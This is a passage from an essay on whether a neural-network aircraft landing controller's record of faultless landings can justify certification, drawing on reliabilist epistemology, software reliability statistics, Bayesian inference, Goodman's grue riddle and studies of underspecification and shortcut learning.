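The 61508 Association's *Technical Guide Proven in Use* (2023) calls the requirements "very demanding". At a minimum, the user needs a formal system for collecting reliability data that separates safe failures from dangerous ones. It would be a safe failure if the network handed control back to the pilots for no reason high above the runway, and a dangerous one if it lowered the nose just before touchdown. An airline that logged only accidents might miss both, since the pilots could correct the dangerous failure in time and not report it.

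Omron, an automation manufacturer, lists further requirements in a help page on the standard. The claimed failure rates must have a sufficient statistical basis, and the assessors must consider the component's complexity, the novelty of its design and the consequences of a failure. The component may then perform only the functions that meet these requirements. Complexity and novelty both count against a neural network. A relay that has opened and closed millions of times is a much easier case, because it does one simple thing and engineers know how it wears out.

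These conditions support a more modest view than the one the reactor suppliers seem to have held. Engineers can apply these conditions, like the FAA's rules on service experience, only if they know which differences between two environments matter. They also have to look for the cause of each failure. They can reproduce a frozen network's bad command, but they may not know which other readings would produce another.

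### Which process has the record?

Reliabilists face a closely related objection called the generality problem, which Earl Conee and Richard Feldman pressed in a 1998 paper. People can describe the process behind any belief or command in many ways, and it may be reliable under one description and unreliable under another. For example, the next landing might be a landing by this network, a landing in a strong crosswind, and a crosswind landing on a wet runway at night. Suppose the 10,000 successful landings included 100 in strong crosswinds, of which two were at night on wet runways. Hoeffding's inequality gives a much wider margin for each narrower description, because fewer landings fit it.

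| Description of the next landing | Past cases | Margin at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| A landing by this network | 10,000 | 1.4 percentage points |
| A landing in a strong crosswind | 100 | 14 percentage points |
| A crosswind landing on a wet runway at night | 2 | 96 percentage points |

All three descriptions are accurate. The broadest one gives the manufacturer the most data but averages over conditions that may differ greatly in risk, and the narrowest leaves almost no data.

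It may also be unclear which version of the network has the record. If the manufacturer retrains the network on last winter's landings, the new weights have never been used in a landing, although the design and training method have a long history. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) discusses medical systems that change through updates like this. It finds computational reliabilism insufficient, at present, to resolve disagreements between a doctor and such a system, so deferring to whichever is more reliable may not settle them. An update also makes the two harder to compare, since the measured reliability belongs to the earlier version.

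The process behind a good record may include people. Durán discusses a system that predicted which pneumonia patients were at risk and rated those with asthma as low-risk. The prediction was statistically accurate, but asthmatic patients did well partly because hospitals gave them more intensive care. Similarly, if pilots chose when to switch the network on and sat ready to take over during all 10,000 landings, the record reflects how the network and pilots performed together, and would be a poor guide to how the network lands without them.

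A defender of the record can reply that the authority can settle the description in advance by defining an operating domain, requiring enough landings in each part of it, and approving the network for nothing else, as medicines regulators approve a drug for particular illnesses. This is a good reply for crosswinds and wet runways, but it works only if the domain lists the conditions that matter to the network. The landing network reads only a few numbers, so its makers have a fair chance of listing the important combinations. A network that landed by camera could be sensitive to shadows or old tyre marks, which nobody might think to list. Grote's *The Allure of Simplicity* treats opacity in medical systems as a problem insofar as it could stop the systems from generalising to new cases or stop doctors from using them well, and the camera network has the first problem.

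Durán's *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (2025) treats reliability as conditional on context. He thinks that when many people began wearing masks, users of a face-recognition system should have suspended their trust in it until the masks came off or its makers had adapted it. He also thinks some systems are only locally reliable, and suggests this is why IBM's Watson for Oncology did worse in South Korea and Denmark than in the United States. Suspending trust is sensible when people can see that conditions have changed, but an airline might not notice that a new height sensor rounds its readings slightly differently.

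### Errors that are rare but serious

"Most of the time" is a very weak standard for a landing system. A network that landed safely 99% of the time would count as reliable in Goldman's sense, but it would make about 100 unsafe landings in 10,000. Humphreys raised a version of this objection in 2020, arguing that one sufficiently serious error can justify withdrawing trust from an algorithm, even if the error is too rare to change its overall success rate.

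Durán accepts that this is a real problem and replies by distinguishing random errors from systematic ones. He thinks users can treat a serious random error as bad luck and go on considering the algorithm reliable. To tell which kind an error is, they can run the algorithm again under similar conditions, and if the same error recurs, it is almost certainly systematic. This reply is of little use to the landing network's manufacturer because the network is frozen, so every error it makes is systematic, apart from hardware faults.

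For systematic errors, Durán recommends suspending trust outside the original conditions, replacing a mistaken reason for trust with a better one, and giving experts the authority to review critical cases. These measures would help engineers after something has gone wrong, as when software that had worked on Ariane 4 rockets failed on the first Ariane 5. But a certification authority has to decide before the first crash. Durán also suspects that Humphreys is asking for more certainty than any theory could provide. The FAA doesn't ask for certainty either, but it requires far more than a process that usually works.

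### How far the comparisons hold

The comparison with drugs is strongest where the evidence comes from randomised trials. Researchers assign patients to a drug or an alternative by chance, so a difference in outcomes is good evidence that the drug caused it. The landing record has no such comparison group, and pilots may have given the network the easier landings. A defender can answer that airlines could randomly assign landings to the network or a conventional autopilot. That would show which does better on average, a considerable improvement on a simple log.

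People tolerate more failures from drugs than from landing systems. A painkiller that does nothing for one patient in a hundred can still be a very good drug, but a landing system that failed once in a hundred landings would be unusable. Doctors often have to choose between a drug that nobody fully understands and no effective treatment, while an airline can usually choose a conventional autopilot, whose engineers know a great deal about why it works. The poor record of medical theories is therefore a reason to distrust explanations in medicine, where knowledge of causes is patchy, but a much weaker reason to distrust them in flight control.

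One difference between pilots and networks is that examiners already know a lot about people. An examiner who sees a pilot land well in several kinds of weather can draw on long experience of how human skill carries over to new situations and how tiredness or distraction weakens it. Nobody has comparable experience with the landing network, which might respond badly to a change in its inputs too small for a pilot to notice. Pilots can also say they are unsure, or abandon an approach that feels wrong. The defender can fairly answer that people often make up their reasons afterwards, and that engineers can test a network in millions of simulated landings, far more than any pilot could fly.

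Networks also differ from pilots in that they can be copied. If a thousand aircraft carry the landing network, they all have the same weights, so a gust that makes one fail will make the others fail in the same situation. Pilots share some weaknesses, such as losing their sense of direction in cloud, but they differ enough that a colleague in the next seat can often catch a mistake. Copying does help the record view, because landings by all thousand aircraft add to one product's record, whereas each pilot has only their own hours. The manufacturer can therefore collect evidence much faster, but passengers on all thousand aircraft are exposed to any flaw in the meantime.

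Whether someone can catch an error also matters in the medical debate. In a review, Blackman finds a compelling case against using black-box algorithms autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks an explanation. A doctor who gets an odd recommendation from a black box can order another test before acting on it. Just above the runway, pilots have only a few seconds to notice a wrong command, so the landing network is much closer to the autonomous case.

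## The view that no feasible record is long enough

An authority willing to rely on the landing network's record still has to ask how many faultless landings would show that failures are rare enough. Two papers from 1993 concluded that, for aviation's strictest targets, nobody could collect that many. Butler and Finelli did the calculations at NASA's Langley Research Center in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Littlewood and Strigini, working in London and Pisa, reached a similar conclusion by a different statistical method in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. Both papers are about programs that people wrote, but most of their arithmetic uses only how often a system fails, so that part applies equally to a network.

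### How long a faultless test must last

Suppose a system fails at a constant average rate of *r* failures per hour. The chance that it runs for *T* hours without failing is then e^(−*rT*). To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below *r*, testers need a faultless run so long that a system failing at that rate would get through it only 5% of the time:

e^(−*rT*) = 0.05, so *T* = ln 20 ÷ *r* ≈ 3.0 ÷ *r*

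For a limit of one failure in a billion hours, *T* is 3 billion hours. The table applies the rule to the FAA's limits for aircraft systems. The FAA does not apply these limits to software errors, so the table shows how many hours a manufacturer would need to meet them by testing alone.

| Class of failure | Limit per flight hour | Faultless hours needed | One aircraft flying continuously | 100 aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year each |
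|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4 months | 4 days |
| Major | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 34 years | 1 year |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 3,400 years | 100 years |
| Catastrophic | 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 10,000 years |

Butler and Finelli give an even longer time, about 1.14 million years for one unit. Their example allows one failure in a billion ten-hour missions, which is ten times stricter, and their figure is the average wait for the first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut the wait to 114 years, but they thought testers could rarely get more than ten copies of such expensive systems.

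The same rule applies to landings. With no failures in 10,000 landings, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 3 in 10,000. This is much lower than the 1.4% from Hoeffding's inequality, but it still allows about one crash every 3,300 landings. If flights last two hours on average, one failure in a billion flight hours is equivalent to two in a billion landings. To show this at 95% confidence, the manufacturer would need 1.5 billion faultless landings, which would take a thousand aircraft landing five times a day about 820 years.

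Littlewood and Strigini point out that the target is less extreme than it sounds. Over the 30-year life of a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, a system that meets the target still has about a 10% chance of causing at least one catastrophic failure, and each aircraft has many such systems.

### Repairs and extra versions

Engineers normally fix a fault when they find one, so the final product should be better than its test history suggests. They can try to estimate how much better with a reliability growth model, which fits a curve to the failures so far and extends it. Butler and Finelli applied one to an experiment in which programmers removed bugs one at a time from six programs. Removing six bugs from the first program reduced its failure probability per input from 98% to less than 0.1%. By extending the curve, Butler and Finelli estimated that the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach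 the aviation target. Testers would have to wait about 340,000 years for the 23rd to appear.

Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in a command and control system, where nearly twelve times as much testing raised the expected time to the next failure less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent errors are found early, so the ones that remain cause errors only rarely. In one study of large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

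Repairs can also introduce new faults. According to Littlewood and Strigini, running the repaired program for a long time without trouble seems to be the only way to become confident that it has no new faults. The problem is worse for the landing network's manufacturer, because retraining may change every weight, whereas a programmer can change one line and show that most of the program is the same as before.

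Another way to lower the failure rate is to have three teams write separate versions of a program and let the aircraft follow the majority. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, the chance that two fail on the same input is about 3 in a trillion. At one input a second, the system would fail about once in 100 million hours. Butler and Finelli calculate that without independence, the chance of failure in an hour could be anything from zero to about 1%.

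Experiments suggest that independent failure is a bad assumption. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence predicts. Littlewood and Strigini's explanation is that some inputs are harder than others, so if one version fails on an input, the others are more likely to fail on it too. Three landing networks could likewise all fail in the same crosswind.

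Testers also can't easily check that shared failures are rare enough. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in 10 million hours. Butler and Finelli note that a century of testing would probably reveal no shared failure. Engineers who took that result as proof that the versions fail independently would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of more than 300.

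### What a clean record predicts

The 95% limit describes what a record can rule out, but passengers care about what will happen next. Littlewood and Strigini address this with Bayesian statistics, which represents a person's beliefs about an unknown failure rate as a probability distribution. Statisticians call this distribution the prior before the person sees the evidence and the posterior afterwards.

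Suppose someone knows nothing about the landing network and treats every failure probability *p* between 0 and 1 as equally likely, which is a uniform prior. For a known *p*, the chance of *n* faultless landings is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Averaged over all values of *p*, it is 1 ÷ (*n* + 1), and the chance of 2*n* faultless landings is 1 ÷ (2*n* + 1). The chance of a second faultless run, given a first of equal length, is therefore

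(*n* + 1) ÷ (2*n* + 1)

After 10,000 faultless landings, the chance that the next 10,000 are also faultless is 10,001 ÷ 20,001, or almost exactly one half. The chance is 91% for the next 1,000 landings and only 9% for the next 100,000. Littlewood and Strigini obtain the same result for running time. Someone who starts out similarly ignorant and wants an even chance of a billion more faultless hours must first see a billion faultless hours.

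A defender of the record could fairly object that nobody is as ignorant as the uniform prior implies. That prior assigns a 99% chance to the network failing on more than one landing in a hundred, and nobody who believed that would have let it land an aircraft even once. Littlewood and Strigini accept that people can quibble about how to represent ignorance, but reply that a different representation cannot close a gap of several orders of magnitude. In one of their examples, a tester wants to conclude that a system has an even chance of running for a million hours without failing, but can test it for only 1,000 hours. The tester essentially has to believe the million-hour figure before starting, so the test adds very little.

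Such strong prior beliefs need a basis, and one candidate is the success of earlier products from the same development process. People often defend DO-178C this way. Under a uniform prior, if all *n* earlier products met their targets, the next one has a probability of (*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2) of meeting its own. After ten successes, the next product still has about an 8% chance of missing its target. Littlewood and Strigini think even this is probably optimistic, because it assumes that the new product is similar to the old ones, and nobody has a convincing measure of similarity. They ask, for instance, how similar an automatic landing system is to a fly-by-wire system. A neural network that lands aircraft seems to differ from both more than they differ from each other.

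Very reliable systems can still exist. Littlewood and Strigini cite the Bell system's telephone switches, which reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. They argue that nobody could have known the switches were this reliable before a great deal of use. The same applies to conventional autopilots, whose makers did not have billions of test hours either, so the argument so far gives no special reason to reject neural networks.

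Engineers have drawn opposite conclusions from this view. Littlewood and Strigini criticised the guidance for airborne software because, as they read it, it required a very low failure probability and then, because nobody could prove that software achieved this, accepted an insufficient method. Looking back on the debate in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they report that other people have used similar arguments to defend this practice, on the ground that an authority can't require an infeasible demonstration. Littlewood and Strigini would prefer authorities to admit that their confidence is limited. An authority could then refuse approval or openly accept a less demanding target, which they regard as a social and political decision about acceptable risk.

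According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating software at the standard's strictest level, but also recognises that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

### Driverless cars, larger fleets and simulators

The problem is easier for cars in one way, because human drivers set a much lower standard than one failure in a billion hours. In the 2016 RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far fully autonomous cars would have to drive to show that they are at least as safe as human drivers. In 2013, American roads had 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles driven.

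| What the test must show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than people's, if no failures occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate to within 20%, if it equals people's | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate lower than people's, if it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

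The bottom row also requires an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover the 11 billion. If the cars were only 5% safer than human drivers, the required distance would be 215 billion miles. When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles autonomously. Robotaxi fleets have since driven far more.

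The same rule gives the figure of 275 million miles, which is 3.0 divided by 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Cars exactly as safe as human drivers would be involved in about three deaths over that distance, on average, and would have only a 5% chance of completing it without one. To have an even chance, they would need to be more than four times as safe.

In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, Jones (2025) calls the 400-year figure for driving 8.8 billion miles "just silly" because it is based on a fleet of only 100 cars. If 100,000 cars each drove for an hour a day, 250 days a year, they would cover the distance in 14 years. This is correct, and it shows that what is "feasible" depends heavily on fleet size. But Kalra and Paddock were asking whether developers could demonstrate safety before they sold the cars. A manufacturer with 100,000 cars on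 public roads has already exposed many people to the risk it is trying to measure.

Strigini, whose message Jones was answering, defends the calculation for anyone whose only evidence is mileage. He agrees that the cars and their use change, although the calculation assumes they stay the same. He still finds it useful to check whether a claim would hold in the best possible conditions, because companies keep claiming great safety on far too little evidence.

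Simulators are a more serious challenge to the 1993 papers. Butler and Finelli thought that testing an input would often take longer than running it in service, because someone has to determine whether the answer was right. Computers have become much faster since then. If a simulated landing takes one second on one processor, a thousand processors could run the landing network through 1.5 billion landings in about 17 days, which could be enough to meet the numerical requirement.

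Littlewood and Strigini acknowledged this change in 2011 but replied that other doubts then become more important, such as whether the test equipment and the program that judges each result are completely trustworthy. The simulator can support a claim of two failures in a billion landings only if it correctly represents almost every dangerous situation that occurs more often than that. If it leaves out a gust that real aircraft meet once in a million landings, the 1.5 billion simulated landings provide no evidence of how the network handles that gust.

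### Combining the record with confidence in the design

The main reply to the 1993 papers relies on the fact that engineers usually know something about a controller before they test it. Peter Bishop, Robin Bloomfield, Littlewood, Strigini, Xingyu Zhao and others have developed conservative Bayesian inference, which asks assessors only for a limited statement they can defend, such as "we are 90% confident that this system has no dangerous fault". *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) explains that many priors fit such a statement, and that the method uses whichever gives the worst prediction. It warns that a complete prior, even a uniform one, adds unjustified assumptions and can make the result dangerously optimistic.

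A case with two hypotheses shows how this works. Suppose the evidence about the landing network's design justifies 90% confidence that no situation in its operating domain would make it crash the aircraft. If this is true, every landing will succeed. In the other 10% of cases, the network has a fault that makes it fail with some probability *p* on each landing. Let *x* be the chance that such a network completes 10,000 landings anyway, which is (1 − *p*)^10,000. The chance of a second faultless run of 10,000, given the first, is

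(0.9 + 0.1*x*²) ÷ (0.9 + 0.1*x*)

The fraction divides the chance of two faultless runs in a row by the chance of one. It is close to 1 both when the fault is frequent (*x* near 0), because the first run would almost certainly have revealed it, and when the fault is extremely rare (*x* near 1), because the second run will probably be faultless too. The fraction is lowest at *x* ≈ 0.487, where the network fails about once in 13,900 landings. It is then 0.9237 ÷ 0.9487, or about 97%. Spreading the 10% over several possible failure rates cannot make the result any lower.

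| Confidence, before the record, that the network has no dangerous fault | Worst-case chance of a second faultless run of equal length |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| 10% | 48% |
| 50% | 83% |
| 90% | 97% |
| 99% | 99.7% |

The chance thus rises from about 50% under the uniform prior to about 97%, although the two figures are not quite comparable because the uniform prior represents one kind of ignorance, not a worst case. If assessors will not commit to any confidence, the worst-case chance is zero, because the network might fail on most landings and have completed the first 10,000 by extraordinary luck.

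Zhao and colleagues also allow assessors to claim less than perfection, for example "we are 90% confident that the failure probability is below a given value". If that value is one in a million landings, the worst-case chance of a second faultless run falls only slightly, to about 96%.

This improves on the 1993 result and makes a record of 10,000 landings much more useful. But it helps mainly in predicting a similar number of future landings. Over the next million landings, the worst-case chance of no failure is 90.5%, hardly more than the 90% that assessors believed before the first landing. The worst-case average chance of failure on the next landing is about 4 in a million, roughly 2,000 times the limit of 2 in a billion.

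The 90% confidence comes close to aviation's target in one respect. If there is at most a 10% chance that the network has a dangerous fault, there is at most a 10% chance that it will ever cause a crash, however long it flies. This matches Littlewood and Strigini's estimate for a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that just meets the target. But the number of crashes could differ greatly. A system that fails once in a billion hours would probably crash at most one aircraft in the fleet's lifetime. A landing network with the worst-case fault would crash one about every three days if each aircraft landed five times a day, until someone grounded the fleet.

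### Finding a prior for an opaque network

The method's conclusion depends heavily on the assessors' starting confidence, as Strigini emphasised in the exchange about driverless cars. For ordinary landing software, engineers can get some of that confidence by checking the code against its requirements. Littlewood and Strigini add that designers can keep a system simple, change as little as possible from a trusted earlier product, and prove certain properties of the design. They argued in 2011 that good development practice is mainly evidence of this kind. Such practice aims to avoid or remove faults altogether, so it supports confidence that a program is perfect better than it supports any particular failure rate above zero.

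Assessors cannot do most of these checks on the landing network's weights, so they have less reason to be confident in the network before it makes any landings. Suppose ordinary software and the network each made 10,000 faultless landings. The landings would be equally good evidence for both, but assessors might reasonably have started out 90% confident that the software was free of faults and only 10% confident that the network was. The worst-case chance of another 10,000 faultless landings would then be 97% for the software and 48% for the network.

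Conventional software may not deserve 90% either. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that engineers had collected little hard evidence of how well good practice works. Nobody recorded, for example, how often a property that engineers had "proved" turned out to be false. An assessor's 90% can therefore be more a professional judgement than a measurement, and the calculation can't correct it if it is wrong.

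Researchers have tried to supply a prior for neural networks. Zhao and colleagues divide a network's error into three parts and match them to stages of development. Their examples are classifiers, which assign labels to inputs such as images. The first part is the error that even the best possible classifier would make, for instance because people disagree about what an image shows. The second is the error added by the best network with the chosen layout, which developers try to reduce when they design the layout. The third is the further error added by the network that training actually produced. Zhao and colleagues propose that careful work at each stage, together with evidence such as formal verification, can give assessors some confidence that the last two parts are zero.

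This gives assessors a sensible list of things to check, but it does not seem to justify a number as high as 90%. Developers do not have the best possible network to compare theirs with, and a network with a small average error during training can still make a serious error in a rare crosswind. Verifying that a network is robust around particular inputs helps only near those inputs, and Zhao and colleagues accept that such evidence is not enough on its own to support a claim about the whole system. They also list open challenges, including the assumptions that the trials are independent and that the conditions of use stay constant.

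In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021), Dong, Huang and colleagues try to use evidence about robustness to estimate the probability that a classifier will misclassify a random input. They estimate how much of each small region of the input space the network gets wrong, then weight the results by how often inputs will fall in each region in operation. They do not require the network to be perfect, since every practical use has some acceptable level of risk. They tried the approach on simulated underwater vehicles and a real ground vehicle, and present the result as a source of the prior knowledge that conservative inference needs.

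The landing network has only a few inputs, so dividing them into small regions is practical. But unlike a classifier, the network issues a long series of commands, each of which affects the readings that follow. One slightly wrong command may be harmless, but twenty in a row may be fatal. To estimate the chance of a crash from errors on single inputs, engineers would need to know how the errors cluster during a landing.

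In *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, Burton (2022) gives a more general reason for caution about measured failure rates. Failures are not spread evenly over a network's possible inputs, and engineers can never know exactly how often a complex environment produces the conditions that trigger them. He therefore thinks black-box tests will typically be insufficient, and that engineers also need evidence about what causes the errors and how well the rest of the system keeps those errors from causing accidents.

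### Targets that testing can reach

These objections don't apply to statistical testing when the target is modest. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that other authors often credited them with a fixed limit on what testing can show, of about one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. They had proposed no such limit and thought it would be absurd to apply one to every system, since systems range from a few lines of code to air traffic control. What testers can show depends on the system, the confidence they want and how much testing they can do.

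A protection system, such as one that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency, has to act only when something else goes wrong, so engineers count its failures per demand. Littlewood and Strigini cite British guidelines that forbid assuming that safety-critical software in a nuclear plant fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. By the rule of three, 30,000 faultless demands would support that claim with 95% confidence, and engineers can simulate that many. The plant's designers then have to get any further safety they need from separate protection. Yet according to Littlewood and Strigini, the protection system of the Sizewell B reactor had to fail no more than once in 10 million demands, and the one for a later British reactor design no more than once in a billion.

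Butler and Finelli found that testing can also reach very strict targets if a system works slowly in normal use but testers can run it quickly. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, about 1.3 years of testing is enough for their ten-hour mission. A flight control system receives ten or more inputs a second, and engineers can do little to slow it down.

Lower targets also make sense where the existing alternative is poor. Littlewood and Strigini mention proposals for robotic surgery, where human surgeons fail quite often, so a moderately dependable robot could reduce the risk to patients. For driverless cars, a large test fleet could cover the mileage Kalra and Paddock calculate for injuries and crashes, though not for deaths.

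The landing network's manufacturer could lower the target by giving the network less to do. Suppose the network only advised the pilots during the approach, while the aircraft was still high enough for them to ignore bad advice, and an error could at worst significantly reduce the safety margin. The limit would then be one failure in 100,000 flight hours, or about one in 50,000 two-hour flights. The manufacturer would need 150,000 faultless approaches, which 100 aircraft landing five times a day could complete in about ten months.

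## The view that a record needs an explanation behind it

A manufacturer that completed those 150,000 approaches would know that failures are rare on approaches like the ones it had flown. The third group in the dispute thinks the manufacturer still wouldn't know which future approaches are like them. A sloping runway might affect the network greatly or not at all, and engineers who can't explain the network's past success can't tell which. More landings of the same sort would not answer this objection, however many there were.

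### Green emeralds and grue ones

Nelson Goodman gave the objection its best-known form in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). Every emerald examined so far has been green, so people expect the next one to be green. Goodman invented the word "grue" to show that the same observations fit a different prediction. An object is grue if it is green and someone observes it before some future date *t*, or if it is blue and nobody observes it before *t*. Every emerald examined so far is therefore grue as well as green. If the observations justify the conclusion that all emeralds are green, they seem to justify equally the conclusion that all emeralds are grue, which would mean that any emerald first observed after *t* will be blue.

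Whether a definition of "grue" has to mention a date depends on which words we start with, so the date doesn't show that "grue" is artificial. Let an object be "bleen" if someone observes it before *t* and it is blue, or if nobody does and it is green. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need a date to define "green", as "grue if observed before *t*, and otherwise bleen". Hume doubted that past regularities justify any prediction. Goodman's riddle arises even for someone who thinks they do, because that person still has to choose which regularity to extend to new cases.

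### Two rules for the same 10,000 landings

The landing network raises the same difficulty without any invented words. Suppose that all 10,000 landings took place on level, dry runways and followed the same path, crossing the start of the runway at 20 metres and losing 1 metre of height for every 20 metres flown. Let *h* be the aircraft's height above the runway and *x* its distance past the start, both in metres. Until the flare, *h* = 20 − *x*/20. The network reads both height and position, so it might have learned either of these rules:

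- Height rule: start the flare when *h* < 15.
- Distance rule: start the flare when *x* > 100.

On every landing in the record, the aircraft was exactly 100 metres along the runway when it came down to 15 metres, so the two rules gave the same commands. They give different commands on a slope.

| Runway | Height rule starts the flare | Distance rule starts the flare |
|---|---|---|
| Level | 100 m along, at a height of 15 m | 100 m along, at a height of 15 m |
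| Falls 2 m in every 100 m | 167 m along, at a height of 15 m | 100 m along, at a height of 17 m |
| Rises 2 m in every 100 m | 71 m along, at a height of 15 m | 100 m along, at a height of 13 m |

On the downhill runway, the distance rule raises the nose too early, and the aircraft may float a long way before touching down. If the runway is also wet, neither command changes, but the aircraft needs more room to stop and may run off the end.

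Bayes' theorem shows why more level landings would not help. The odds that the network follows the height rule and not the distance rule are

odds after the record = odds before × P(record | height rule) ÷ P(record | distance rule)

Both rules predict the 10,000 good landings equally well, so those landings don't change the odds between them. A single landing on a steep slope could change the odds a lot.

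Real flights vary more than this, which makes the record more informative. When a gust lifts the aircraft above its usual path, height no longer corresponds to distance in the usual way, and the network's response is then evidence about which rule it follows. But someone has to think of the distance rule to look for that evidence, and the network might be relying on some other coincidence in its data that gusts don't affect.

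### Norton on the facts that license an induction

In *The Material Theory of Induction*, the philosopher of science John Norton (2020) argues that background facts about the particular subject separate good inductions from bad ones, and that no universal rule of logic does. In a 2003 paper he compared inferring that all samples of bismuth melt at 271°C because some do with inferring that all samples of wax melt at 91°C because some do. The two inferences have the same form, but only the one about bismuth is good. Bismuth is an element, and samples of an element generally melt at the same temperature, whereas "wax" names many different mixtures. A thousand more samples from the same candle would not improve the inference about wax.

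Good background facts can make a very small record enough to support a general conclusion. One of Norton's examples is Marie Curie, who had only tiny amounts of radium chloride but generalised about its crystals. Her conclusion was reasonable because chemists already knew that a given substance usually crystallises in a characteristic form.

On this theory, facts about emeralds are the reason to prefer "green" to "grue". Traces of chromium or vanadium give emeralds their colour, and nothing known about those metals suggests that they will behave differently after a certain date. Norton's general claim is open to dispute, since the failure of every universal logic of induction so far does not prove that none exists. A certification authority can stay neutral on that and still accept that engineers rely on such facts when they decide what a test result applies to.

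Some of these facts are available even for an opaque network. The landing network has no clock among its inputs and its weights are frozen, so it can't be following a rule that changes on a certain date. That excludes the closest equivalents of "grue" without anyone interpreting the weights. But no comparable fact about the wiring excludes the distance rule.

### Steel and the extrapolator's circle

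Changing conditions create a further problem, which Daniel Steel called the extrapolator's circle in *Across the Boundaries* (2008). Suppose toxicologists find that a substance causes cancer in rats and want to know whether it does so in people. They have to know that rats and people are alike in the ways that matter. If they could learn this only by studying the substance in people, they would no longer need the evidence from rats.

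Steel proposes that researchers first work out the mechanism by which the substance causes cancer in the animal. They then compare the species only at the steps in it where a difference is likely, which takes much less knowledge than a full account of the human case. One of his examples is aflatoxin, a mould poison that readily causes liver cancer in rats but not in mice. Researchers can compare how rat, mouse and human livers process the poison to judge which animal is the better guide to people.

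Engineers can do the same with a conventional autopilot. If its code starts the flare at a certain height, a slope can affect this step only through the height reading. They can therefore check how the height sensor behaves over sloping ground instead of repeating 10,000 landings on sloping runways. With the landing network, they can't identify the step to check. They have to test the whole system again on slopes or restrict its approval to level runways, and they will do neither if they haven't realized that slope might matter.

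The objection to opaque systems is therefore limited to predictions about new conditions. The landing record supports predictions about conditions very similar to those in the log. To use the record to predict landings in different conditions, engineers need an explanation that tells them which differences matter.

### Networks with the same score and different behaviour

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) looked for cases like the distance rule in practical systems. Their search addresses a possible objection from a defender of the record, that the rule is a philosopher's invention and training would not produce anything like it. The researchers call a training process underspecified when it could return many different networks that do equally well on held-out data, which are examples from the same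 source that developers set aside for testing.

To find out whether such networks behave differently elsewhere, they trained 50 copies of the image classifier ResNet-50. The copies had the same layout, data and settings, and differed only in the random seed, a number that determines random choices such as the starting weights. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger classifier already trained on 300 million images. They then ran stress tests with images chosen to differ from the training data. Some were heavily corrupted, and others showed familiar objects in unusual settings.

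| Test images | ResNet-50: average accuracy (standard deviation, in points) | BiT: average accuracy (standard deviation, in points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Unusual settings | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The copies were almost equally accurate on ordinary images, but the spread in accuracy among the ResNet-50 copies was about 20 times as large on pixelated ones. A copy's score on ordinary images also gave little indication of its score on the corrupted ones, so developers could not have used test records to pick the best copy.

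Most of the drop in accuracy was common to all the copies. The average ResNet-50 lost 56 percentage points on pixelated images, far more than the differences between copies. Underspecification explains those differences but not the overall drop. The results are still a problem for anyone relying on a record alone, because networks with nearly the same record behaved differently in new conditions.

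In a medical case closer to certification, from the same paper, D'Amour and colleagues trained ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, again changing only the random starting weights in the last stage of training. They compared two of the networks closely. The two networks' probabilities matched the actual rates of disease about equally well for the four types of camera in the training data, but were clearly different for a fifth type. A hospital that chose between the two on their records could not have known which would work better with a new camera.

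The landing network's developers therefore have a reason to include simulated slopes in any robustness analysis. If their separately trained networks gave different outputs on those slopes, the training data evidently did not determine how a network should respond to them.

### A robot that followed the camera

Sometimes the training data favour the wrong rule so strongly that every copy is likely to learn it. Researchers call it shortcut learning when a network relies on something that accompanies the right answer in its data but has no real connection with it. D'Amour and colleagues mention a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions.

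Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, found a shortcut in robot controllers that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. They fine-tuned a controller called π0 on two sets of demonstrations. The robot always carried out instruction C with the camera in position A in one set, and instruction D with the camera in position B in the other. When they put the camera in position A and gave instruction D, the robot carried out C. The controller had learned to choose the task from the camera position and ignore the instruction, which fitted every demonstration.

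They also worked out how strongly an irrelevant feature, such as camera position, can be linked to the task in data of this kind. For two equally large sets that share no camera positions and no tasks, the link on a scale from 0 to 1 is

4 ÷ (*C* + 4)

where *C* is the total variety of positions and tasks within the sets, measured in bits. With one position and one task in each set, *C* is 0 and the link is 1, so the camera position reveals the task completely. With eight equally common positions and eight equally common tasks in each set, *C* is 12 and the link falls to 0.25. If the two sets share all their positions and tasks in equal proportions, it disappears.

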